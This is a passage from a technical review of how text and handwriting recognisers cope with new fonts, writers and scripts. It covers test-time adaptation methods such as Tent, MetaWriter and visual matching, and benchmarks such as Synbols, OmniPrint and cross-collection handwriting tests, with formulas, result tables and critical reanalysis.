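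*GlotOCR Bench* (2026) concludes that current text readers still struggle beyond a handful of the scripts in Unicode. People who think a model must represent strokes and parts might say that these systems have memorised common scripts without learning how writing works in general. Another possible explanation is that the systems don't know which character each glyph stands for. A system that has never trained on a script can't work this out, however well it analyses the strokes. BPL didn't have to, because it always received an example of each character. Giving a text reader one labelled glyph for every character in an unfamiliar script would help to separate the two explanations. If its accuracy then rose to the level it reaches on familiar scripts, it had mostly lacked the names of the characters. If it still confused them, the problem would more likely be how it represents their shapes.

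## The view that a model should adapt to a new style when it meets it

Some researchers use invariant features, varied training images or built-in strokes to prepare a classifier for new styles in advance. Others think it should keep adjusting after training, because the images it has to read contain information about their style. A printed page usually has one main font, and a handwritten letter usually has one writer, so the clear characters can help the classifier read the unclear ones.

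### What characters from one source share

Sarkar and Nagy (2000), in *Classification of style-constrained pattern-fields*, applied this idea to the digits of a ZIP code, which all come from the same unknown writer or printer. To score a possible reading $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a classifier of this kind considers each style $s$ in turn and adds up the results:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_s P(s) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid y_i, s)$$

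A classifier that reads each digit separately in effect lets every digit have a different style.

Suppose half of all writers draw a 1 with a long upstroke and a 7 with a bar through it. The other half draw a plain 1 and a 7 without a bar. Each writer follows their own habit 90% of the time and uses the other form otherwise. If 1s and 7s are equally common, a mark with an upstroke and no bar is equally likely to be either digit. But if the digit beside it is clearly a 7 with a bar, the writer probably belongs to the first half, and the probability that the unclear mark is a 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

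Sarkar and Nagy (2005) point out in *Style consistent classification of isogenous patterns* that this dependence between characters exists even when the style is unknown. *Style context with second-order statistics* reports that modelling the dependence cut the error rate on groups of four handwritten digits by up to 20%.

One person's 4 can also look identical to another person's 9. A fixed classifier that reads one character at a time must then get one of them wrong, however varied its training images were. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) make the related argument that the more variety a single set of decision boundaries has to cover, the less well it suits any particular case.

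### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation averages a model's predictions over altered copies of an image, without changing the model. Whether it helps depends on why the model was wrong. The table gives invented probabilities that a model assigns to 4 for two images of a 4, with the rest going to 9. One image comes from a writer with a shaky hand, and the other from a writer who always closes the top of a 4.

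| Version of the image | Shaky 4 | Closed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Slanted slightly left | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Slanted slightly right | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The model misreads both originals as 9. Averaging corrects the shaky 4, because the error depends on the exact position of the strokes and disappears when they move. It can't correct the closed 4, because every copy still has a closed top. Averaging therefore works best on accidental variation and does little about a consistent feature of the style, unless one of the alterations removes that feature.

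MEMO also makes altered copies, but it changes the model's weights to make the average prediction more confident, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). In this example, it would make the model more confident that the shaky image is a 4 and that the closed one is a 9.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain layers that put each feature on a standard scale. If a feature has the value $a$, the layer computes

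$$a' = \gamma\, \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training images. To adapt the network, a program can replace them with values from a batch of test images, without changing any other part of the network.

Suppose a feature that responds to vertical strokes had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, but thin strokes in a new font reduce these to 5 and 2. A value of 7 is high for this font. Normalising it with the training statistics gives −0.75, as if the stroke were weaker than average, while using the new font's statistics gives +1.

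Adapting to a batch's statistics only works if the batch differs from the training images in little besides style. On a page of accounts with mostly zeros, a feature that responds to closed loops will have a high average because of the symbols, and subtracting that average removes some of the evidence that they are zeros. A batch that mixes bold and light fonts gives statistics that suit neither. Small batches give unreliable estimates, which is why Sun and colleagues chose a different kind of normalisation for a method that adapts to single images.

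### Tent

Tent uses new statistics and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, had no labels for the test images, so they trained the network to be more certain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one symbol has all the probability, and highest when all symbols are equally probable. Entropy is a plausible substitute for a label because confident predictions are more often correct, as Wang and colleagues found on distorted photographs.

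For each batch of test images, the program does the following:

1. Calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for every feature from the batch.
2. Predict the symbols.
3. Change $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy of those predictions.
4. Use the changed values for the next batch.

These values make up less than 1% of the network's weights. Updating all the weights never did better than leaving the network unadapted.

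Wang and colleagues trained a network on the photographed house numbers of SVHN and adapted it to three other sets of digits. The table shows error rates:

| Method | MNIST | MNIST-M | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 39.7% | 19.3% |
| New normalisation statistics | 15.7% | 39.7% | 18.0% |
| Tent, one pass through the test images | 10.0% | 37.0% | 16.3% |
| Tent, ten passes | 8.2% | 36.8% | 14.4% |
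| Adversarial training on both sets | 15.0% | 33.4% | 18.9% |
| Self-supervised training on both sets | 11.1% | 22.2% | 18.4% |

The last two methods train on the labelled house numbers and unlabelled images of the new digits together, so they need far more data and computation. Tent did better than both methods on MNIST and USPS, but much worse than the self-supervised method on MNIST-M, which has cluttered colour backgrounds. Updating only the normalisation statistics made no difference on MNIST-M.

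In these tests, Tent went through all the test images before giving its final answers. When it answered as the images arrived, its error on MNIST after one pass was 12.5%. Wang and colleagues also adapted it to MNIST's training images, without their labels, and then tested it on the test images. The error after ten passes was 6.5%, so Tent had adjusted to MNIST's style in general and not just to the test images.

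In the reverse direction, a network trained on MNIST misread 71.3% of house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. The self-supervised method, which could still use the labelled MNIST digits, reduced the error to 38.7%.

### How entropy minimisation strengthens an error

Take an image of a 4 to which a network gives a probability of 0.4 for 4 and 0.6 for 9. The entropy is 0.67. Raising the probability of 9 to 0.8 would lower the entropy to 0.50. Moving towards the right answer would first raise it, to a maximum of 0.69 when both digits have a probability of 0.5. If $d$ is the score for 9 minus the score for 4, the slope of the entropy is

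$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial d} = -d\, p_4\, p_9$$

This is negative whenever 9 is ahead, so each small step to reduce the entropy increases 9's lead. On a single image, entropy minimisation can only increase the network's confidence in its current answer.

Tent can correct errors because all the images in a batch share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the network classifies most of a writer's 4s correctly but with low confidence, the changes that raise its confidence on them may also raise the probability of a 4 in the doubtful image above 0.5. If it classifies most of them as 9s, the same process can turn the remaining correct answers into errors. This may be why Tent failed on the house numbers, where more than two-thirds of the initial answers were wrong.

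Later methods are more selective about which images they use. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), another survey, notes that errors can accumulate during entropy minimisation. It also describes the finding behind one method, EATA, that adapting to high-entropy images can reduce accuracy. EATA therefore uses only images whose entropy is below a threshold. This excludes the doubtful 4, but it still admits a 4 that the network classifies as a 9 with a probability of 0.99, because the entropy is only 0.06, well below the threshold.

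A network that predicts 1 with certainty for every image also has zero entropy in its predictions. SHOT, a related method, discourages this by rewarding variety in the predictions across many images. But most of the digits on the page of accounts are 0, so rewarding variety could push some predictions towards other digits.

### Test-time training with a side task

A designer can avoid rewarding confidence by giving the network a second task whose answers need no human labels. Sun and colleagues rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle as well as name the object. The two tasks share the early layers, with weights $\theta_e$, and have separate later layers, with weights $\theta_m$ for naming and $\theta_s$ for rotation. Training minimises both losses:

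$$\min_{\theta_e,\, \theta_m,\, \theta_s}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell_m(x_i, y_i;\, \theta_e, \theta_m) + \ell_s(x_i;\, \theta_e, \theta_s) \Big]$$

When a test image $x$ arrives, the program rotates it in the same way and adjusts the shared layers to predict the rotation better:

$$\theta_e^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta_e}\; \ell_s(x;\, \theta_e, \theta_s)$$

The program then classifies the object using $\theta_e^{*}$ and $\theta_m$. In the standard version, it takes ten small steps for each image and restores the original weights afterwards. In the online version, it takes one step and keeps the updated weights for the next image, which assumes that the style stays the same or changes gradually.

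Better rotation prediction helps only if it changes the shared layers in a direction that also improves naming. Sun and colleagues proved this for a simple class of models. On 75 sets of distorted photographs, they found a correlation of 0.93 between how closely the directions for the two tasks agreed and how much the standard version reduced the error.

Sun and colleagues didn't test the method on symbols, and predicting rotation looks like a poor side task for digits. A 0 or an 8 can look the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Even with photographs, they saw no improvement on airplanes, which can look normal at any angle against the sky. Many of the airplane images also had black margins that showed how they had been rotated.

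Some of the benefit comes from training with the rotation side task, before any adaptation. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, this training lowered the error from 17.4% to 16.7%, and adapting at test time lowered it further to 15.9%. If the adapted network had been compared only with one that never trained on rotations, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from adaptation.

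### Adapting to one writer

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses a different side task, in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image. This suits handwriting better than rotation does, because the missing strokes have to fit the visible ones. Gu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a handwriting recogniser, *MetaWriter*, on this idea. It adapts by changing only the padding, the values that a convolutional layer adds around the edge of its input. These are normally zeros, but here they make up about 1% of the model's adjustable values.

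Filling in strokes well doesn't guarantee reading them well, so Gu and colleagues trained the starting values of the padding for this purpose:

1. Take some lines by one writer and hide parts of them.
2. Change the padding by one step that improves the reconstruction of the hidden parts.
3. Use the changed padding to read other lines by the same writer, whose correct text is known.
4. Adjust the starting values to reduce the reading loss in step 3.

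After training on many writers, the program should have starting values from which a step that improves reconstruction also improves reading. It can then adapt to a new writer using only the reconstruction step, which needs no transcriptions.

Simon, Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Writer Adaptation via Multimodal In-Context Learning*, object that a model can learn to redraw a writer's strokes without learning to distinguish letters that the writer makes look alike. Their own recogniser keeps the same weights for every writer and receives up to nine lines by the new writer, with transcriptions, placed above the line it has to read.

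To make the recogniser use these examples, Simon and colleagues replace every character in the transcriptions with a number that gives its order of first appearance. "Banana" becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. The recogniser must output numbers too, so it can only identify an n by finding a similar shape in the examples and reading off its number. A separate code marks characters that don't appear in the examples. With two lines of examples, the recogniser needs this code for fewer than 10% of characters. Simon and colleagues then align its output with that of an ordinary recogniser and keep the more confident answer for each character.

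Both groups measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text:

| Method | Lines from the writer | IAM (English) | RIMES (French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWriter's baseline | None | 4.14% | 2.92% |
| MetaWriter | One, without text | 3.46% | 2.31% |
| MetaWriter | Five, without text | 3.36% | 2.19% |
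| MetaWriter | All available, without text | 3.32% | 2.13% |
| Simon and colleagues' baseline | None | 4.22% | 2.91% |
| Simon and colleagues | One, with text | 4.20% | 2.83% |
| Simon and colleagues | Nine, with text | 3.92% | 2.34% |

MetaWriter has the lower error rates and needs less from the user, but Simon and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce its results despite extensive tuning. Gu and colleagues list a version of MetaWriter without adjustable padding, which has an error rate of 3.51% on IAM. If that version doesn't adapt in some other way, about three-quarters of the improvement comes from training and a quarter from fitting the model to the writer.

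The gains Simon and colleagues report may also come from combining two recognisers, which often improves accuracy even if neither adapts. They didn't try combining two ordinary ones. Still, the error rate fell steadily as they added examples, which combination alone wouldn't explain. The ordinary recogniser read some writers' handwriting more accurately, so the examples don't help with every hand. On RIMES, *DocTTT* (2025), which adjusts a model's weights to each test input, has an error rate of 2.33%, almost the same as their method's.

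### Reading by visual matching

*Adaptive Text Recognition through Visual Matching* (Zhang, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) describes a model that receives a line of text and a second image showing one glyph of each character in the alphabet, side by side. The model reads the line by finding where each glyph recurs, so changing the glyphs is enough to prepare it for another font.

A convolutional encoder $\Phi$ turns both images into sequences of feature vectors. The model compares position $i$ in the row of glyphs $g$ with position $j$ in the line of text $x$:

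$$S_{ij} = \frac{\Phi(g)_i \cdot \Phi(x)_j}{\lVert \Phi(g)_i \rVert\, \lVert \Phi(x)_j \rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do, and 0 when they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. If the line contains an n, the map $S$ should have a bright square where that n crosses the example n.

The map alone is ambiguous, since part of an m looks like an n and part of a w looks like a v. To deal with this, the decoder first supplements the map with the width of each glyph and the positions being compared. It then uses attention, which adjusts each column of the map using the others, to strengthen consistent matches and weaken the rest. Finally, it combines the scores across each glyph's width to get a probability for each character at each position in the line. The decoder receives similarities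 instead of letter shapes, so it can handle an alphabet of a different size.

The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{CTC}} + \lambda L_{\text{sim}}, \qquad L_{\text{sim}} = -\sum_j \ln q_j$$

$L_{\text{CTC}}$ adds up the probabilities of all the ways of spacing the correct text along the line and penalises a low total. $L_{\text{sim}}$ trains the encoder directly, and $q_j$ is the softmax probability of the correct glyph, computed from the similarities at position $j$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, and training failed when $\lambda$ was below 0.05.

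### The FontSynth test

To test the model on unseen fonts, Zhang and colleagues made FontSynth, a set of English text lines in computer fonts. They sorted the fonts by name into regular, bold, light and italic, and trained on 50 from each category. The 251 test fonts had none of these words in their names. The table shows character error rates as they added categories to the training set. Baek's and Chowdhury's models are recognisers from other research groups, and Tesseract is a widely used text reader that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and retrained:

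| Model | Regular | + bold | + light | + italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek, CTC version | 17.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Baek, attention version | 16.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Tesseract | 19.2% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| Chowdhury | 16.2% | 12.6% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Matching, glyphs from a training font | 9.8% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Matching, glyphs from the test font | 9.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

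Matching had an error rate of 9.4% with 50 regular fonts. Zhang and colleagues write that the competing methods' error rates stayed above 10% even with all 200 fonts. This is true of three of them, but the paper's table gives Tesseract an error rate of 9.1%.

The model in the last row also has an advantage over the competing methods, because it receives glyphs from the font it is about to read. The row above it is the fairer comparison. There, the program tries glyphs from the training fonts and picks the font that gives the most certain matches, measured by entropy. It still outperforms every competing method, so most of the benefit comes from learning to compare shapes rather than from having glyphs from the test font. Using those glyphs lowers the error by only 0.4 points with one training category, but by 1.6 points with four.

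Matching is also less impressive on whole words. With all four categories, it misread 22.4% of words using the test font's glyphs and 21.8% using a training font's, compared with 23.6% for Baek's attention version. On scans of old English books, matching misread 14.9% of words and Baek's CTC version 12.9%. Matching did better on the scans only when a language model, which favours probable sequences of letters, was added to both. The error rates were then 8.0% for matching and 11.4% for Baek's version.

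Comparing glyphs is also not enough without a decoder. When Zhang and colleagues read the characters straight from the encoder's output, the error with one font category rose from 9.4% to 49.0%. Training the full model on handwritten characters from Omniglot as well as the 200 fonts reduced its error to 3.5%. Given one glyph for each character, the same model read lines in Omniglot alphabets it had not been trained on with an error rate of 7.9%. This supports the suggestion that text-reading models fail on unfamiliar scripts partly because they haven't been given the character each glyph stands for.

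### What has to be available at test time

The methods depend on quite different things:

| Method | Needed at test time | Special training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over copies | One image and a list of label-preserving changes | No |
| New normalisation statistics | A batch in one style with a typical mix of symbols | No |
| Tent | The same, plus mostly correct initial answers | No |
| Test-time training | One image and a side task that suits it | Yes |
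| MetaWriter | A few lines known to be by one writer | Yes |
| Simon and colleagues' recogniser | Several lines by the writer, with their text | Yes |
| Visual matching | A glyph of every character, ideally from the same font | Yes |

Several of these methods need someone to know where one style ends and another begins. A form filled in by two people, or a page with a handwritten note in the margin, can give a program examples from the wrong style. Experiments usually avoid this problem. Wang et al. and Sun et al. shuffled their test images, so each stretch had a similar mix of categories and the same kind of distortion. Real text arrives in order, so a few lines may contain many e's and no capital Q.

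A model that adapts using labelled examples avoids the danger of learning from its own mistakes, but someone has to supply the labels. Transcribing nine lines is little work if the writer filled a whole notebook, but hardly worthwhile for a single postcard. A shop sign with four letters in an unusual typeface has no other lines to transcribe.

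## Does accuracy hold on styles left out of training?

Published tests seem to conflict on whether networks trained on varied styles can read new ones. In one test, a network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on fonts left out of training. In another, two word-recognition models trained on a few fonts perform poorly on new ones. But the tests differ in the number of training fonts, in how they choose the fonts to leave out, and in what else changes along with the font.

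### How Synbols divides its images

*Synbols* (Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of the tests on single letters. Its program picks a character and one of more than a thousand open-source fonts. It sets the letter's position, size, rotation and whether it is bold or italic, then fills the letter and its background with colour gradients. It saves each image, usually at 32 by 32 pixels, with a record of these choices, which testers can use to divide the images by any one property.

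The main data set has 100,000 images of small letters in 1,120 fonts. Lacoste and colleagues used 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and divided them in three ways:

- A random split ignores the properties, so the same fonts and angles occur in training and testing.
- A stratified split tests the network on values of one property that are absent from training. For fonts, the program assigns whole fonts at random, which puts about 670 in training and 220 in testing. For a numerical property such as rotation, it sorts the images and tests on the fifth with the highest values.
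- A compositional split leaves out combinations of two properties. Training might include large upright letters and small tilted ones, for instance, but no large tilted ones.

The table shows accuracy on each split. ResNet-12 is a convolutional network with 12 layers, and the wide network has 28. The two small networks each have four convolutional layers. One averages its features over all positions before the final layer, and the other has separate final weights for each position.

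| Network | Random split | New fonts | New rotations | New combinations of rotation and size | New horizontal positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 | 95.4% | 94.6% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-12, augmented | 97.2% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 94.4% | 96.8% |
| Wide network, augmented | 97.4% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Small network, averaging | 70.1% | 69.7% | 48.3% | 54.9% | 65.5% |
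| Small network, separate weights | 68.5% | 67.2% | 5.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% |

### Why new fonts did so little harm

ResNet-12's error rate rises from 4.6% to 5.4% on new fonts, an error ratio of 1.2. On new rotations it rises to 17.6%, a ratio of 3.9. Lacoste and colleagues conclude that character recognition is robust to fonts outside the training set, but they add in a footnote that this is not too surprising, because there are so many fonts and many are similar. They had removed nearly identical fonts, which they found by training a network to tell fonts apart and seeing which ones it confused. Similar fonts remained, so a typical test font probably resembled several in the training set.

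The comparison with rotation is also uneven, because the test fonts are a random sample from the same collection as the training fonts, while the test rotations all lie beyond one end of the training range. If the program had left out scattered angles instead, training on 4 and 6 degrees and testing on 5, accuracy would probably have hardly changed. A font test as severe as the rotation test would leave out the fonts at one extreme of some property, such as the fifth with the heaviest strokes.

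Morpho-MNIST, a set of tools by Castro and colleagues, would allow a similar test on handwriting. It measures properties such as the thickness, slant and length of the strokes in each MNIST digit. It can also thin or thicken a digit, add a swelling or break a stroke. A tester could train a network on digits with thin and medium strokes, then test it on one set of held-out digits, thickened by increasing amounts, so that only the thickness changes.

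Augmentation halves the loss on new rotations, but partly because it puts some of those rotations into the training data. According to the appendix, Lacoste and colleagues rotated the training images by up to 10 degrees either way, so some images moved into the range set aside for testing.

The two small networks have the same convolutional layers, but on new positions (last column of the table), the one with separate final weights for each position loses 24 points and the averaging one loses 5. This supports the suggestion that the convolutional network discussed earlier misread shifted MNIST digits because of its final layers rather than its pattern detectors.

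An accuracy drop can also reflect how hard the test images are. In another stratified split, the test letters were larger than any in training, and the small network with separate weights reached 71.8% accuracy, higher than on the random split. Lacoste and colleagues point out that large letters are easier to classify. Randomly chosen fonts can also be easier or harder than average, especially if some don't work properly. Two of the 1,120 fonts drew a rectangle instead of every letter, and a third drew a barcode with a tiny letter beside it. If all three had been among the about 220 test fonts, they would have made up 1.3% of the test images, more than ResNet-12's entire drop in accuracy. Lacoste and colleagues have since removed them from the program.

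These results also depend on what the program can draw. In the peer reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Synbols* (2020), one reviewer says that the choice of attributes may bias the images, and another asks whether the findings would carry over to large photographs. Open-source fonts are mostly designed for reading, so a random sample will contain few letters as odd as the ones that interested Hofstadter.

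### Naming the font of a new letter

Lacoste and colleagues also reversed the task. They trained networks to name the font, using images with less variation in size and rotation and no bold or italic, and then tested them on letters absent from training:

| Network | Letters seen in training | New letters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12 | 39.4% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-12, augmented | 57.4% | 34.0% |
| Wide network | 23.1% | 16.9% |
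| Wide network, augmented | 68.4% | 35.4% |

The best network loses nearly half its accuracy on new letters. Lacoste and colleagues take this as a hint that many of its correct answers came from memorising pairs of symbol and font. A network could learn how "a" and "g" each look in a font without learning what the two have in common. Still, random guessing among 1,120 fonts would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so even then the network recognises a good deal of the font's style.

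The font classifier may have generalised to new letters much less well than the letter classifier did to new fonts because its training data was less varied. The letter classifier learned each letter from about 670 fonts, while the font classifier learned each font from only a few dozen symbols, with about 54 training images per font. Some letters also contain little information about their font. A lowercase l in a plain typeface is just a vertical line, so its font would be hard to identify even after training on that letter.

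Lacoste and colleagues tested how much font information a network keeps when it learns to recognise characters. They trained prototypical networks, which compare a test image with a few examples, on characters from 14 languages. Given five examples of each of five new characters, these networks were right 95.7% of the time. When they had to tell five fonts apart, their accuracy was 43.1%, against 72.5% for networks trained on fonts. Guessing would give 20% on either task. Learning to recognise characters therefore removed much of the font information, but not all of it.

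### One example of a new symbol

Sun and colleagues, who made OmniPrint, also trained prototypical networks, but gave them as little as one example of each new character. They drew 1,409 characters from many scripts and used 900 for training and 360 for testing. In each test, the network had to choose between five characters. Sun and colleagues made five versions of the data, each adding a kind of variation to the one before:

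| Variation in the images | One example each | Five examples each |
|---|---|---|
| One font, with slightly bent strokes | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Many fonts | 83.4% | 93.6% |
| Rotation, slant and perspective | 75.2% | 88.6% |
| Colours | 62.7% | 79.2% |
| Textured backgrounds | 61.5% | 77.1% |

With one example, varying the fonts lowers accuracy by 14 points. For MAML, the other few-shot method described earlier, the drop is 10 points. On Synbols, new fonts lower accuracy by less than a point. But Synbols tests whether a network can read a known symbol in a new font, while OmniPrint tests whether it can recognise a new symbol in one font after seeing it in another. The fonts in OmniPrint needn't be new, because Sun and colleagues set aside characters for testing but not fonts.

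If the only example of a lowercase a has a hook over its bowl and the test image is a plain round a, nothing in the example shows that the hook is optional. A network trained on Synbols has learned from hundreds of fonts that both forms are an a, so it usually recognises a round a in a new font. The two results are therefore compatible. Both suggest that a network needs examples of how a particular symbol varies, and that learning how other symbols vary only partly makes up for not having them.

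The five-example results fit this explanation. The gap between one font and many shrinks from 14.2 points to 5.6, since five examples are likely to show more of a symbol's forms. Sun and colleagues also made tests in which all the images had similar rotation and slant. These tests were easier, as expected if much of the difficulty comes from differences in style between the example and the test image.

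### The easier direction of domain adaptation

In domain adaptation, a network trains on labelled images in one style together with unlabelled images in the style it will have to read. Sun and colleagues tried five methods on 31 characters, moving between the last three versions of their data. The table gives the average accuracy of the five methods and the accuracy of DSAN, the best of them:

| Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Average | DSAN |
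|---|---|---|---|
| Black on white | Coloured | 42.9% | 79.3% |
| Coloured | Black on white | 73.2% | 96.9% |
| Black on white | Textured | 42.3% | 66.4% |
| Textured | Black on white | 61.7% | 93.5% |
| Coloured | Textured | 55.7% | 80.5% |
| Textured | Coloured | 57.7% | 82.8% |

Moving from the harder images to the easier ones works better. Tent showed the same pattern with house numbers and MNIST. A network trained on letters in many colours has to recognise them despite changes of colour, while one trained on black letters could rely on dark ink. But some of the difference must come from the target, because black letters on white are easier to recognise whatever the network was trained on. Accuracy without adaptation would help to separate these explanations, but Sun and colleagues don't report it. The DAN method also failed in the easier direction, with accuracy of 3.2% to 3.5%, about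 the same as guessing among 31 characters.

These three versions all use the same kind of font variety but differ in colour and background. The finding is therefore about surface appearance and may not hold for a change from, say, decorative to plain typefaces, or the reverse.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues did change the shapes between training and testing. They trained networks on 30,000 digits drawn from fonts, bent and slanted to resemble MNIST, and adapted the networks to the MNIST test images without their labels. Accuracy ranged from 92.4% to 98.2% across the five methods. Font digits can evidently prepare a network to read handwriting if it also has unlabelled handwriting to adapt to.

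### Word readers trained on one to five fonts

In *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition Models*, Siddiqui, Sizikova and colleagues (2020) trained text-recognition models on one, three or five fonts. They used two designs made for reading text in photographs and trained both from scratch on English words in white letters on black. One design, CTC, predicts the character at each position separately. The other uses attention and predicts each letter partly from the letters before it. The smallest training set used only Courier, the second added Arial and Comic Sans, and the third also added Bookman Old Style and a bold italic Courier.

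Both designs failed on fonts they hadn't been trained on, even after training on several others. CTC did slightly better when trained on three fonts and tested on five. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on the exact letter shapes of the training fonts.

The apparent conflict with the Synbols result may come from the number of training fonts, which was three here and 670 in Synbols. Bookman Old Style does not closely resemble Courier, Arial or Comic Sans. In FontSynth, the test of whole text lines described earlier, the ordinary recognisers made fewer errors as the number of training fonts rose from 50 to 200. Measuring word accuracy could also make the failure on new fonts look much worse than it would on single letters, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. A model that reads each letter correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others,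 gets only 59% of five-letter words right.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and occlusion, which covers part of each word with a black area. Adding noise to the training images improved accuracy on partly covered words by roughly 18%. Training on one kind of change can therefore make a network more robust to another, as happened with shifted digits on MNIST-C. Training on noise may have helped here because noise and occlusion both hide parts of the letters. Siddiqui and colleagues contradict themselves on which half of a word the models need more, but they conclude that covering the bottom does less harm.

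Word length can affect accuracy independently of style. When trained only on five-letter words, the attention model read words of other lengths badly, while the CTC model did much better. A tester who changed the font and the typical word length together could easily blame the font for errors caused by length.

### Handwriting from other collections

Real collections of handwriting differ in many ways at once. In *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025) trained eight recognisers on each of seven collections and tested them on the other six, giving 336 cases. The collections range from a medieval Latin manuscript to modern letters and are in English, French, Spanish, German and Latin.

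Accuracy fell sharply on collections the recognisers had not trained on. Their average character error rates were 5.3% to 9.7% on new pages from the training collection and 37.4% to 53.9% on other collections. The higher averages are still best cases, because they include only the training collection that gave the fewest errors for each test collection. Larger models did no better than small ones.

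Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then looked for the cause by measuring how far apart two collections are. For the visual difference, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, on collection $S$. If $A_S$ is this network and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are images from collection $T$, the visual divergence is the average error in rebuilding them:

$$V(S, T) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert A_S(x_i) - x_i \rVert^2$$

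For the textual difference, they counted how often each sequence of one to five characters occurs in each collection. They compared the frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined earlier:

$$D(S, T) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{n=1}^{5} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_n^S \,\|\, P_n^T\big)$$

Here $P_n^S$ gives the frequencies of sequences of length $n$ in collection $S$. English and German texts, for instance, differ in how often "sch" occurs.

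A factor analysis, which summarises many measurements using a few underlying factors, produced one factor made up mostly of textual divergence and another made up mostly of visual divergence. The textual factor correlated at 0.62 with error on new collections, and the visual factor at −0.3. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza conclude that differences in text matter most and visual differences matter less.

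### How much of the error comes from style

The negative sign is a reason to be cautious about the visual measure because, taken literally, it means that recognisers made fewer errors on collections that looked less like their training images. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza nevertheless interpret it as showing that visual difference modestly reduces accuracy.

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza show in their supplement that pairs with low visual divergence have similar stroke density, which may explain the sign of the correlation. The German collection and Bentham, a set of English manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries, are one such pair, yet CRNN, one of the recognisers, misread 75.4% of characters in Bentham after training on the German collection. The modern French letters of RIMES and the Spanish manuscript Rodrigo, from 1545, are among the most different pairs by this measure,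 but CRNN's error was only 47.1% when it was trained on RIMES and tested on Rodrigo. The autoencoder seems to respond to the amount and darkness of the ink and little to letter shapes. A weak correlation with this measure is therefore poor evidence that letter shapes don't matter.

Collections in different languages also have different writers, who often lived in different centuries and learned different scripts at school. A correlation across only seven collections can't separate the effect of textual divergence from the effects of these other differences.

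An experiment with artificial training text does better. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza drew lines of text in each of the five languages using 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting. The language of the training text changes while the pool of fonts stays the same, so a difference in error between languages can't be due to a different choice of fonts. The table gives CRNN's character error rates:

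| Test collection | Trained on its own handwriting | Trained on fonts, same language | Trained on fonts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (English) | 6.4% | 11.9% | 19.5–20.7% |
| George Washington (English) | 8.2% | 16.9% | 26.3–27.4% |
| Bentham (English) | 4.7% | 26.9% | 31.7–34.5% |
| RIMES (French) | 3.7% | 17.0% | 22.3–25.3% |
| Saint Gall (Latin) | 7.2% | 21.4% | 25.8–28.8% |
| Rodrigo (Spanish) | 1.7% | 22.2% | 27.2–28.3% |
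| ICFHR 2016 (German) | 5.2% | 77.6% | 78.1–79.4% |

Training on the wrong language adds between 4 and 11 points on six of the collections, so the text matters. Some of this may come from letters that are rare in the training language. Spanish uses very few k's and w's, for example, so a recogniser trained on Spanish sees few examples of letters that are common in English. The rest probably comes from learned letter sequences. When a letter is unclear, a recogniser may output one that often follows the preceding letters, which causes errors in a language with different sequences. Consistent with this, recognisers that predict each letter from earlier ones lost more accuracy than CTC models when the language changed.

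Even with the right language, the errors remain far above those of a recogniser trained on the collection itself. On five of the seven collections, this gap is larger than the effect of language. On the German collection, the right language lowers the error by less than two points, to 77.6%. Style doesn't explain the whole gap, because the artificial lines are modern text and also differ from old manuscripts in vocabulary, spelling and page condition. Even so, style looks like a bigger part of the problem than the factor analysis suggests.

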